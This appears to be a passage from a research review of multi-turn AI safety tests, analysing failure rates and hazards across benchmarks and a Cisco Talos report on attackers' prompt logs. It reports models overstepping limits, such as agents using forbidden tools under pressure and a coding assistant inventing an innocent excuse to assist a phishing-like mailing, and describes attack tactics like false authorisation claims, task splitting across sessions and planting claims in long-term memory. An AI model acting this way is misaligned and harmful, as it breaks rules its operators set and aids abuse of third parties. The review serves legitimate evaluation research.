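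The patients want emotional support, and a model fails if it goes beyond what a chatbot can responsibly offer. The six kinds of violation are promising that everything will be fine, taking on a professional's role, encouraging dependence on the chatbot, confirming a harmful belief, condoning self-harm, and giving direct medical advice. GPT-5.2 wrote the patient profiles, each with a life story, a 20-turn plan and a description of the replies that count as a violation for that patient. Under the plan, the patient builds rapport in turns 1 to 6, tests the limits of the chatbot's role in turns 7 to 12, and then uses urgency or a forced choice to press for a violation.

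On the fixed schedule, the patient follows the plan. In the adaptive version, the planner looks for signs that the model's refusals are weakening. The patient rephrases the concern or keeps the pressure steady after a firm refusal, and presses harder on the same point after a partial concession. One patient, a recently sober father who distrusts the health system, wants the chatbot to act as his private sponsor. Under adaptive pressure, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed to strict, confidential nightly check-ins, which counted as a violation.

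| Model | Violations, fixed | Violations, adaptive | Mean turn of first violation, fixed | Mean turn, adaptive | Turns earlier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 88% | 9.14 | 3.64 | 5.50 (4.20 to 6.76) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 88% | 9.77 | 6.25 | 3.52 (1.72 to 5.33) |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 88% | 8.69 | 4.02 | 4.67 (3.40 to 6.00) |
| All three | 87.3% | 88% | 9.21 | 4.64 | |

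The two versions produced 131 and 132 violations in 150 conversations, so adaptation seems to have made no difference to whether the models failed within 20 turns. That limit was long enough for nearly every conversation to fail in both versions. With a limit of five turns, the adaptive patients would have looked far more effective.

The difference in timing is large, but adaptation may not explain all of it. Cheng and colleagues also told the adaptive patients to escalate more aggressively, while the fixed plans ruled out direct high-risk requests in the early turns. A fixed schedule that escalated faster might have closed some of the gap. Another way to separate the two effects would be to send the messages an adaptive patient wrote for one model, unchanged, to another model.

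The most common violation in both versions was unconditional reassurance, which made up 56.5% of violations on the fixed schedule and 48.5% under adaptive pressure. Taking on a professional role accounted for 20.5% of all violations and encouraging dependence for 12.1%. Direct medical advice was rare. The fixed schedule produced a wider variety of failures per patient type, whereas the adaptive planner tended to find one weakness and return to it. For patients with substance use disorders, every violation under adaptive pressure involved encouraging dependence. An adaptive attacker may therefore find a failure sooner but reveal fewer kinds of failure.

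GPT-5.2 played the patient, the planner and the judge, with a single agent doing both the planning and the judging. If GPT-5.2 misreads a certain kind of reply, the error can affect both the pressure and the score. The researchers limited this problem by setting the criteria in advance. They also checked the logs for 20 patients, but they don't report how often they agreed with the judge. Each conversation ended at its first violation, so the results can't show whether the tested model would have recovered later.

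A more basic gap is that every patient escalates. Suppose a model had a 10% chance of overstepping at each turn, whatever the patient wrote. Over 20 turns, the chance of at least one violation would be

1 − 0.9^20

or about 88%, the same as the observed rate. The violation rate alone therefore cannot show that pressure had any effect. That would take conversations of the same length with patients who are anxious but don't push.

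### A pressure scale for agents

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) specifies the pressure in much more detail. It tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and AI systems that copy or entrench themselves. Each scenario gives the agent two tools that could complete its task. The instructions forbid one and describe the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the system is at fault, not its request.

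In the shop example, the assistant would have to settle the complaint about the kettle while the tool for booking repairs kept failing. The refund tool would close the case at once, but the assistant isn't allowed to use it, so it should leave the task unfinished.

The test applies pressure along six dimensions: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own future, offers of greater power, and weak oversight. Each dimension has five components, and each component has eleven levels, from 0 (no pressure) to 10 (catastrophe). The test uses only levels 1 to 9. The components of time pressure include the deadline, which shrinks from more than six months at level 1 to less than an hour at level 9, and the frequency of progress checks, which rises from monthly to every second.

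Sehwag and colleagues combined these levels into a sequence of 12 increasingly intense messages for each dimension. The senders also become more senior, from automated notifications to executives or board members. The messages don't respond to anything the agent does, which is one reason the researchers call the method a stress test and not a jailbreak.

An agent first gets up to 12 steps without pressure, then up to 12 more after each message that applies pressure. A step is a message or a tool call by the agent, so a full run can contain 156 steps but only 13 messages from outside. The run ends early if the agent uses the forbidden tool.

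Across 12 models, the agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end of the full run. They seemed to know the rule, since they answered "no" over 99% of the time when the researchers asked whether the tool was allowed. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average to 64.2%, even though the warning about its consequences stayed the same.

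The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% overstates the effect of the messages, because a full run gives the agent up to 13 times as many steps to fail in. The permitted tool also keeps returning errors, which may itself add pressure. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), longer tasks and unreliable tools each made agents break more of their constraints.

A fairer comparison looks at one stage at a time, since every stage has the same 12-step limit. Sehwag and colleagues report what share of each model's failures occurred at each stage. From those shares it is possible to estimate how often an agent failed at a stage if it had not failed before:

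| Model | Failed before any pressure | Failed after the mildest message, if still compliant | Failed after the strongest message, if still compliant | Failed by the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | about 4% | about 0.1% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | about 4% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | about 11% | about 4% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | about 28% | about 1% | 77.8% |
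| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | about 34% | about 0.4% | 79.0% |

For GPT-4o and especially Gemini 2.0 Flash, the mildest message made failure much more likely, and extra steps can't explain the increase. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed little sign of an immediate effect. Even the jump for Gemini 2.0 Flash may not be a response to pressure. After a dozen steps of errors, any new message might prompt the agent to try something else, and the test has no neutral message for comparison.

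The low figures for the strongest message may understate the effect of strong pressure. By the time that message was sent, the scenarios in which the agent was most likely to fail had already dropped out, and the agent had a long record of compliance in its history. Because every run goes from mild to strong, the test cannot separate the effect of a message's intensity from the effect of its position. Researchers could use the same scale to separate them by starting some runs with the strongest message, but the published results don't include that experiment.

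The type of pressure mattered less than the choice of model. Average failure rates ranged only from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for financial pressure.

Like TACT-Bench, PropensityBench records which tool the agent called, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was harmful. The agent has a legitimate goal and a forbidden shortcut, and the messages make the goal more urgent but never ask for the shortcut. PropensityBench therefore measures something different from a multi-turn attack. A model could resist a manipulative customer and still take the shortcut when the repair tool fails, or the reverse.

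### One wrong alternative per turn

Using questions with known answers also avoids the need for a judge of harm. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions from three medical sources. The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong answer. If it chooses correctly, the next message presents another wrong answer and asks whether the model wants to keep its choice or switch. This continues until the model switches or the wrong answers run out.

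The user's wording is neutral, with no argument, claim of authority or sign of annoyance. The score is the share of questions on which the model chose correctly every time, so a small error rate on each choice has a larger effect on the score. A model that makes the right choice 90% of the time would make four correct choices in a row only 66% of the time (0.9^4).

The same models also answered the same questions with all the options visible at once. This is a good control because a model that consistently picked the same option as best would score the same in both formats.

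| Question set | Average of 17 models, all options at once | Average, one at a time | GPT-5.2, all options at once | GPT-5.2, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | 57.4% | 41.0% | 90.5% | 89.8% |
| Indian medical entrance questions | 59.3% | 42.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Case challenges from JAMA journals | 52.5% | 38.9% | 78.5% | 76.2% |

GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, lost almost nothing. Three Qwen 3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, strongly affected the averages. Their scores fell to about 6% on the licensing questions and 13% on the other two sets. A model guessing at random between two options would get through four choices 6.25% of the time and three choices 12.5% of the time. The three models therefore seem to have been answering almost at random, perhaps because they handled the format badly, so their results are weak evidence about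 gradual persuasion. Some of the loss in other models may also be chance, because the researchers left the usual randomness in the models' output and a model can make a mistake at each extra choice.

A second version removes the correct answer, so the model should keep choosing "none of the above". The models did worse on this version. On the licensing questions, GPT-5.2 kept choosing it to the end 69.5% of the time, and the average was 25.0%. Guo and colleagues conclude that conversation reduces justified refusals to choose about twice as much as it reduces correct answers. That conclusion is doubtful because they seem to have measured the decline from the wrong baseline. Their starting figures for this version are identical to the accuracy figures from the first version, for all 17 models and all three question sets.

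A third version tests whether the model changes its answer when it should. Without this check, a model could score perfectly by never changing its answer. After the model has rejected one wrong answer, the user suggests either the correct answer or another wrong one. On the licensing questions, GPT-5.2 accepted 93.1% of correct suggestions and 4.2% of wrong ones. On the JAMA cases, GPT-4o accepted 94.4% of correct suggestions but also 53.0% of wrong ones.

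The test measures whether a model gives reliable answers, not whether it refuses harmful requests. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, a reliable assistant will keep saying so when a customer asks whether the period might be 60 or 90 days. The same assistant might still grant a refund on day 45 to a customer who accepts the rule but begs for an exception.

### Simulated users at four conversation lengths

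*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI companions, which play a friend or romantic partner. Each of its 1,300 settings has a simulated user, a companion character and a situation designed to provoke one specific harmful behaviour, such as insulting the user, manipulating them or encouraging self-harm. Ten models played the companion in separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns.

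Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user as an adaptive attacker, with instructions to respond to the companion's latest message and keep up the pressure if the companion deflected or tried to calm things down. The companion saw only its character description and the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 then read each conversation and marked it unsafe if any reply showed the harmful behaviour.

| Model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
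|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| Average of ten models | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

A one-turn test would have missed much of the risk and some differences between models. MiniMax-M3 looked safer than Gemini 3.8 Flash after one turn but failed more than twice as often over seven. The averages also hide specific weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Luna failed in only 3.8% of conversations overall but in 27% of those about infidelity, where the companion might profess love for somebody other than the user.

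Longer conversations gave the models more chances to fail, so the rising rates do not prove that the models became weaker as the conversation went on.

Liao and colleagues also found that, of the seven-turn conversations marked unsafe, 16.4% had their first unsafe reply at turn 1 and 43.6% had it after turn 3. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table. Since 28.1% of seven-turn conversations were unsafe, only about 4.6% of all seven-turn conversations failed at turn 1. But 9.8% of one-turn conversations failed, and the opening turn should be much the same in both. One possible explanation is that the judge, which had to quote evidence from the conversation, often quoted the clearest unsafe reply and passed over an earlier one. If so, failures started earlier than reported.

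The judge's overall verdicts look sound. Of 390 conversations, it labeled 18.7% unsafe and the human reviewers labeled 17.3% unsafe. Their agreement score was 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

The choice of simulated user made a much bigger difference. The team tried four models as the user, with the same 130 settings and the same three companions. The failure rate was 5.1% when GPT-4o mini played the user and 18.7% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. The team chose Gemini 3.8 Flash for the main test because it provoked the most failures. That is a sensible choice for finding weaknesses, but it means that the published rates reflect a fairly skilful simulated user. Gemini 3.8 Flash was not the most effective user against every companion. GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 3.1% of conversations with Gemini 3.8 Flash but in 6.9% when another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna played the user. With about 130 conversations in each group,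 that is a difference of only five failures, but it suggests that the ranking of companions may depend partly on which model plays the user.

Repeating the test with a different simulated user changes the amount of pressure applied, even when the instructions are identical. A fixed set of messages avoids this problem.

### Pressure, adaptation and controls

The four tests have different strengths:

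| Test | How it specifies pressure | Whether the pressure adapts | Comparison without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A three-phase plan for each patient | In one of the two versions | None |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Six dimensions with graded levels, in 12 messages | No | A first stage without pressure messages, but no neutral messages later |
| Guo and colleagues | One new alternative per turn, in the same words | No | The same questions with all options at once |
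| Liao and colleagues | An instruction to keep pressing | Yes | None, since even the one-turn conversations apply pressure |

The tests that specify pressure most exactly do not adapt, while a model sets the amount of pressure in the one test that always adapts. Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, but researchers can still record the attacker's messages and rate their intensity afterwards, or run both fixed and adaptive pressure on the same cases, as Cheng and colleagues did.

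Missing controls are easier to fix. Any of the conversational tests could include a user who talks for just as long about the same problem without pressing for anything. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) shows the value of a matched control in a test of agents that make business decisions in simulated economies. In one economy, the agents had to meet a cost target that became stricter every ten periods, until it fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five of the eight models ended up paying an illegal wage. Every model obeyed the law in an otherwise identical control where the target did not become stricter, so the difficulty of the task cannot explain the violations.

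Even this control does not show whether the gradual increase in pressure mattered. The violations appeared abruptly, once the target could no longer be met legally, and the same models might have broken the law just as often if the target had been 2,200 yuan from the start. Each of the four tests in the table also increases the pressure or adds challenges as the conversation goes on, but none compares this with applying the full pressure from the start and holding it there.

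## Whether safety wears down over a conversation or fails early

Several of the tests above recorded more failures in longer conversations, but each extra turn also gives the model another chance to fail. The hazard at each turn, which is the probability that the model fails at that turn if it has not failed earlier, helps to show whether its safety also weakens as the conversation continues.

### Hazard and survival

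If T is the turn at which a conversation first fails, the hazard at turn t is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

Survival is the chance of getting through the first t turns without a failure. A conversation has to get through each of those turns in order, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Suppose the shop's assistant has a 5% chance of granting the forbidden refund at every turn, however long the customer has been asking. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated separate conversations, so 40% of conversations fail by turn 10 and 64% by turn 20, even though the assistant is no more likely to give in at turn 20 than at turn 1. *TRACE* (2026) shows that, in general, the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each turn. For ten turns in the shop, that limit is 50%, compared with the actual 40%.

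*SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, estimates survival with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical statistics. If n conversations reach a turn without a failure and d of them fail there, the estimator multiplies survival by 1 − d/n. A conversation that reaches the ten-turn limit without a failure is "censored", meaning that nobody knows whether it would have failed later.

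A falling hazard also doesn't necessarily mean that individual conversations get safer as they go on. Suppose half of the shop's customers have a story that always has a 20% chance of working at each turn, and the other half have one that always has a 2% chance. The average hazard still falls, because the conversations with the better story tend to fail early and drop out.

| Turn | Hazard, 5% for everyone | Failed so far | Hazard, mixed customers | Failed so far |
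|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 7.5% | 38% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 4.5% | 54% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 2.4% | 66% |

By turn 20 the two totals are nearly the same, although the failures came at very different times. Mixing strong and weak cases pushes the average hazard down in later turns, so a falling hazard in pooled data is weak evidence that a model becomes more resistant during a conversation. A rising hazard is better evidence that it becomes less resistant.

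Jamil and Schmitt published enough detail to calculate the hazards for their 4,000 medical conversations:

| Turn | Unsafe replies, all conversations | Conversations not yet failed | First failures | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 4,000 | 1,054 | 26.4% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 2,946 | 1,585 | 53.8% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 1,361 | 225 | 16.5% |

The share of unsafe replies was still high at turn 3, but most of them came from conversations that had already failed. Among conversations that had not, the risk of a first failure had dropped by more than two-thirds. Part of the drop comes from the mix of models, because Grok 4.3 and two Claude models made up 37.5% of conversations at the start but 61% of those that reached turn 3 without a failure. However, the risk also peaked at turn 2 for each of the eight models. Over the three turns, it went from 15% to 22% to 4% for Grok 4.3, and from 26% to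 89% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Models also recovered in 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at turn 2, giving a safe reply at turn 3. The share of safe replies can therefore stay level while other conversations fail for the first time.

*MultiTurnPSB* (2026), another medical test, shows a similar early jump. When a live attacker wrote the messages, GPT-4.1 mini's unsafe rate was 77.7% by turn 2 and 78.8% by turn 4. These figures are shares of replies, so they don't measure how many conversations first failed after turn 2.

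### Open models over 51 replies

The longest conversations come from *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, which Salmani and Lewis published in September 2026. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons.

Each target model played both sides of the conversation, with one set of instructions for the assistant and another for a "shadow user" who kept pursuing the harmful goal. Neither side was therefore more capable than the other. Because each target also faced a different attacker, the results don't support a ranking of the models, and Salmani and Lewis don't attempt one.

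Salmani and Lewis count depth in messages. The opening request is depth 0, the target's replies have odd numbers, and the shadow user's messages have even numbers. Depth 11 is therefore the target's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its fifty-first. They sometimes call these 11 and 101 turns, but in this report's count they are 6 and 51 turns.

In the short version of the test, the target and the shadow user each wrote two alternatives at every step, and the conversation continued from both. By depth 11 this produced a tree with 2,048 paths. The researchers grew ten trees for each combination of model and request. Longer trees would have been too large, so in the long version they ran 2,500 conversations without branches for each combination. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

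| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline is large and appears in all six rows. The conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so the last column shows how many of the fifty-first replies were safe. The number of conversations that stayed safe throughout, which a survival curve would show, could be much lower.

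The first column is also less precise than it looks. Each tree contains only two first replies, so ten trees contain 20, which would explain why every figure in the column is a multiple of five. Even if all 20 replies were safe, the true safe rate could be as low as 83%.

Salmani and Lewis checked whether the targets were simply facing harsher messages. The shadow user's messages generally became safer over time, according to the same classifier, while the target's replies became less safe. From about depth 30 or 40, the classifier rated about half or more of the shadow user's messages as safe for much of the conversation. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign of accumulation, but note that a message rated safe can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly, for example by asking for more detail on the previous answer.

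The judge could also explain some of the decline. Salmani and Lewis warn that a classifier that reads the whole conversation may respond to its increasingly adversarial content. It might then label a harmless late reply as unsafe. They used one classifier and no human labels, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Frontier models over ten rounds

Owiredu-Ashley (March 2026) reported a very different pattern in *ADVERSA*. He ran 15 conversations, one for each combination of five harmful goals and three targets (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2), with a limit of ten turns. Four conversations ended in failure, three in the first turn and one in the second. The other 11 reached the limit without a failure.

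The attacker was a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Owiredu-Ashley had trained on 10,724 adversarial examples. He built it because ordinary models often refuse to write attacks. GPT-4 refused about 85% of the time in his preliminary tests. The attacker could read the whole conversation but not the judges' scores.

The three target models also acted as judges, so each conversation had one judge scoring its own model's replies. The judges used a scale from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (complete compliance), with 3 for general information that nobody could act on. A conversation stopped and counted as a failure when the median score reached 4.

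In the three round-1 failures, the attacker presented the request as legitimate academic or professional work, and all three judges gave each reply a 5. In the round-2 failure, GPT-5.2 refused the opening request, then complied when the attacker presented it as a security-awareness exercise. This was the only case where a later turn succeeded after an earlier one failed.

#### How much 15 conversations can show

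Four failures in 15 conversations is a rate of 26.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 55%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the conversations were independent, when they share five goals and one goal accounts for two of the four failures.

The timing of the failures is more informative than their overall rate. The hazard was 3 in 15 (20%) in round 1, 1 in 12 (8%) in round 2, and zero after that. If the four failures were spread evenly over the 112 rounds that the judges scored, the hazard would be 3.6% per round. At that hazard, three or more failures in round 1 would happen only about 1.5% of the time. The early cluster is therefore probably not luck, but differences between the goals could easily explain it, as with the two kinds of customer in the shop.

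The absence of late failures is weaker evidence. The judges scored at least 85 rounds after round 2 and found no failures, but those rounds come from only 11 conversations. Zero failures in 11 conversations is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28% over the remaining eight rounds.

#### When the attacker fails

The attacker refused to write a message three times, all in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each refusal used up a round without testing the target, which makes the target look more resistant than it is. Owiredu-Ashley is right to report this, since many studies don't, but he overstates the share of attacks lost. He writes that Gemini missed three of ten possible attacks, but its five conversations lasted 41 rounds in total, so it missed three of 41.

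A more serious problem appeared in earlier trial runs of 30 rounds. After about 15 rounds, the attacker began to abandon its goal and copy the target's friendly tone, and by rounds 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley calls this attacker drift and blames the training data, which consisted of single messages. He then cut the limit to ten rounds and instructed the attacker not to mirror the target. If some drift remained, the lack of failures in later rounds may be due to weaker attacks rather than the target's resistance.

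Attacker drift may also have affected Salmani and Lewis's test, where the shadow user's messages grew milder, but the targets' replies still got worse.

#### The later version and its judges

A later version of the paper, by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, contains only the same 15 conversations. It describes a larger replication in progress, which would run five trials for each pairing of seven goals with four targets, or 140 conversations in total. It also mentions a planned comparison with single-turn attacks.

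The later version adds figures for how often two judges gave the same score. Claude and GPT-5.2 agreed on 59.8% of replies, Gemini and GPT-5.2 on 51.8%, and Claude and Gemini on 40.9%. This agreement is weaker than it seems, because nearly all the scores were 1 or 2, and two judges picking scores at random from the overall distribution would agree about 38% of the time.

Disagreement between the judges does not affect the four failures, because all three judges scored each of them at 4 or above, but it makes the claim about the other 11 conversations less certain. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues say that scores in those conversations varied in the early rounds and settled at 1 or 2 by rounds 6 to 10, which they interpret as the targets recognising a persistent attack and becoming firmer. Their grid of scores shows two conversations at 3 in round 7, though none above 2 after that. Much of the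 remaining trend is a shift from 2 to 1, the distinction the judges disagreed about most.

The two versions also describe the judging differently. According to the first, each judge saw only the current reply, while according to the later one, each judge also saw the full conversation. The results are identical, so one of the descriptions must be wrong. This matters for claims about trends because a judge who can see nine earlier refusals may score the tenth reply differently.

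### Putting both results on the same scale

The two studies seem to contradict each other. In one, safety wore down over 51 replies, while in the other it failed immediately or not at all. Converting the first study's results to a rate per reply removes some of the conflict.

For GPT-OSS-20B on the weapons request, the share of safe replies fell from 1.00 to 0.55 over five further replies, and then to 0.38 over another 45. The average proportional loss per reply was

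1 − (0.55 / 1.00)^(1/5) = 11.3% up to the sixth reply

1 − (0.38 / 0.55)^(1/45) = 0.8% after it

The other rows give similar results:

| Model and request | Loss per reply, 1st to 6th | Loss per reply, 6th to 51st |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 12.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 9.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 14.9% | 2.0% |
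| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 12.3% | 0.8% |

The loss was 7 to 15 times faster in the first six replies than afterwards. Even if the true starting rate for GPT-OSS-20B was 83% rather than 100%, the early loss would still be about 8% per reply. So in the longest test available, too, most of the loss happens early, within the range that ADVERSA covered. The slower loss afterwards still removed another 16 to 23 percentage points over 45 replies, which a ten-turn test would miss.

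These rates equal hazards only under two assumptions. One is that the samples are comparable, even though the figures for the sixth reply come from branching trees and those for the fifty-first from single conversations. This is reasonable, since Salmani and Lewis report that the two versions agree at the depths they share.

The other assumption is that an unsafe conversation never becomes safe again, and Jamil and Schmitt's results show that this can be false. Without it, the early figure is a minimum. At least 45% of the GPT-OSS-20B conversations must have failed by the sixth reply, and some that were safe then may have failed earlier and recovered. The later figure could be wrong in a more important way, because a hazard that never changes could produce nearly the same results. If at every turn a safe conversation had a 14% chance of turning unsafe and an unsafe one had a 9% chance of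 turning safe, the share of safe replies would fall from 100% to about 56% at the sixth reply and 39% at the fifty-first, almost exactly what Salmani and Lewis measured.

The same curve therefore fits two explanations, neither of which requires the model to become weaker with each turn. If conversations never recover, the hazard fell sharply and 38% of them lasted 51 replies without a failure. If they recover at the rate in the example, the hazard stayed at 14% and almost none lasted that long. Recording the turn of the first unsafe reply in each conversation would distinguish between the two, and Salmani and Lewis recommend measuring it in future.

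Some disagreement with ADVERSA remains, and the small sample alone doesn't explain it. Twelve of its conversations got past round 1. If they had then failed at 11% per round, about five would have failed by round 6, and the chance of seeing one failure or none would be under 1%.

The opening message probably explains part of the difference. Salmani and Lewis began with a fixed harmful request, which the targets nearly always handled safely, and started the persuasion at turn 2. ADVERSA's attacker could disguise the request from the start, so its round 1 is closer to their turn 2. Jamil and Schmitt's hazard also peaked at turn 2, when the user first reframed the request. ADVERSA also tested much larger commercial models and used a different threshold for unsafe replies. Llama Guard could classify a reply with general information as unsafe, but such a reply scored only 3 in ADVERSA.

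The turn at which a model fails also depends on the attacker's pace. Cheng and colleagues found that the average first violation moved from turn 9.21 to turn 4.64 under adaptive pressure. A failure may therefore come early because the attack was fast, or late because the attacker waited before asking.

### Wrong answers over eight rounds

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) is the largest study to model the hazard directly. It covers 36,951 turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each conversation starts with one of 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. If the model answers correctly, the user challenges it up to eight times, for example by asking if it is sure, claiming expertise, being rude or suggesting a wrong answer. The conversation counts as failed when the model first gives an inconsistent answer, so the study measures wrong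 answers rather than harmful ones.

The researchers wanted to know whether changes in the user's messages predict failure. They converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the drift between consecutive messages:

drift_t = 1 − cos(e_(t−1), e_t)

The result is 0 for two messages with the same meaning and rises as their meanings diverge. Cumulative drift is the sum of these values up to the current turn.

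A sudden jump between messages was associated with a much higher hazard of failure, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Li, Krishnan and Padman describe such jumps as catastrophic shocks. But every message in this test challenges the same answer, so the users never really change the subject. A large jump may mark the point where the user goes from a short "are you sure?" to naming a wrong answer. If so, the kind of message, rather than the abruptness of the change, could be causing the failure.

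High cumulative drift, by contrast, appeared to protect the models. The researchers suggest that models adapt to a conversation that evolves gradually. A simpler possibility is that long survival produces high drift, because cumulative drift is a running total that cannot fall. With a drift of 0.3 between each pair of messages, a conversation that fails at turn 3 has a total of 0.6 and one that lasts eight turns has 2.1.

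The researchers used a Cox model, which compares conversations that have reached the same turn, so the growth of the total over time should not bias the result. Selection still could, because a conversation that has survived several large jumps probably involves an easy question or a confident model, and would have a lower hazard for that reason.

Li, Krishnan and Padman also used accelerated failure time models, which predict how long each conversation will last from summaries of the whole conversation. These models are much more affected by the problem if the summaries stop at the first error, which seems likely because the 36,951 turns cannot all come from full eight-round conversations. The paper cites the agreement between the two methods as evidence that the protective effect is not an artefact, but the accelerated failure time models would show such an effect even if drift did nothing.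 A fairer test would compare total drift over the first three turns among conversations that survived to turn 4.

Another passage in the paper contradicts the protective effect. In it, conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift lasted a median of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk ones lasted at least 7.8. This may be a labelling mistake, since a table gives the same two figures for conversations the Cox model rated as high and low risk.

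The study does contain some evidence that safety weakens as a conversation goes on. Of 140 held-out conversations, 88 failed, on average at round 5.7. A constant hazard of about 12% per round would produce the same number of failures within eight rounds, but at an average of round 3.9, so the hazard must have risen. Pooling different questions and models would tend to make the measured hazard fall, so the true rise may be larger.

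This conclusion could be wrong if the more forceful challenges tended to come later, because the pressure would have grown without the models weakening. The sample size also casts doubt on it. The researchers say they set aside a fifth of the conversations, which would be more than 900, but the sample is a fifth of the 700 questions. They may have combined the nine models' answers in a way that affects the timing.

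These results, like those on Guo and colleagues' medical questions, concern the reliability of answers. A model that abandons a correct answer after six challenges might still refuse a harmful request after many more.

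## Evidence from products in use

In nearly every study so far, researchers set up the conversation to test a model. Real users may behave differently. Public information about them comes mostly from logs found on attackers' computers, statements by developers, and lawsuits.

### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save the user's messages on the user's machine. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) describes such records, which Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, collected from criminals and from people whose purpose was less clear.

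Talos reports that most of the time the user claimed to have permission and the model complied, and it found no elaborate jailbreaks. Users said that they owned the server, or that the work was for a security competition or a bug bounty (in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws).

One case looks much like a multi-turn test. A man wanted to send email to tens of millions of old addresses, and the model called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When he argued that it was legal, the model conceded the general point but kept its main objection. It dropped that objection after he said that the recipients were former members of his own website. The file names contradicted him, but the model made up an innocent explanation for them.

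The shop's assistant could check a claim about a late parcel against the delivery records, but a coding assistant often can't check a user's claim to own a server. A judge who has only the transcript can't always tell whether the model failed, because the same request may be legitimate if it comes from the server's real owner.

In another case, the model became more cautious as the conversation went on. It gave a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic to a user who said he was testing his home network. When later messages suggested that he controlled nearly 2,000 television devices, the model began to object and kept objecting. An attack test that stopped at the first success would have missed the later resistance.

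#### Tasks split across sessions

Talos also found users who split risky work across several sessions and files. The most extreme example was Hephaestus, a toolkit for automated break-ins. It divided an operation among more than a dozen AI agents and 15 written playbooks, and described each step in neutral language. No agent received the whole objective, and Talos found little or no sign that the models refused.

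A test confined to one conversation cannot detect this, because each new session normally starts with an empty history. Suppose the customer with the kettle asks the assistant in one chat to add a note to the order saying the parcel came late, then asks in a second chat for the waiver that applies to late parcels. The first chat contains no request for a refund, and in the second the assistant finds a note that seems to justify one. A judge could reasonably pass either chat alone, and would have to read both to see that the note came from the customer.

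Each restart in an automated attack pursues the whole forbidden goal again, and the judge scores the replies against that goal, so restarts don't test whether an attacker can split the goal across sessions. To cover splitting, a test would have to let the attacker carry material from one session to the next and score the combined result.

Other tactics in the logs fall outside the usual test. One fraudster wrote a claim of authorisation into the assistant's long-term memory, so that every later session began with it. Another user met resistance from one model and switched to an uncensored one.

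Talos doesn't say how many users or conversations its logs cover, so readers can't turn "most of the time" into a success rate. The sample probably also favours successful attempts, since a person who gives up after one refusal leaves little to find. The logs do include some refusals, such as when models asked a novice bug hunter for proof of authorisation and declined to run an exploit against a live website. The logs are good evidence that people use false claims and task splitting, but weak on how often these work.

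### What Cisco's 88% measures

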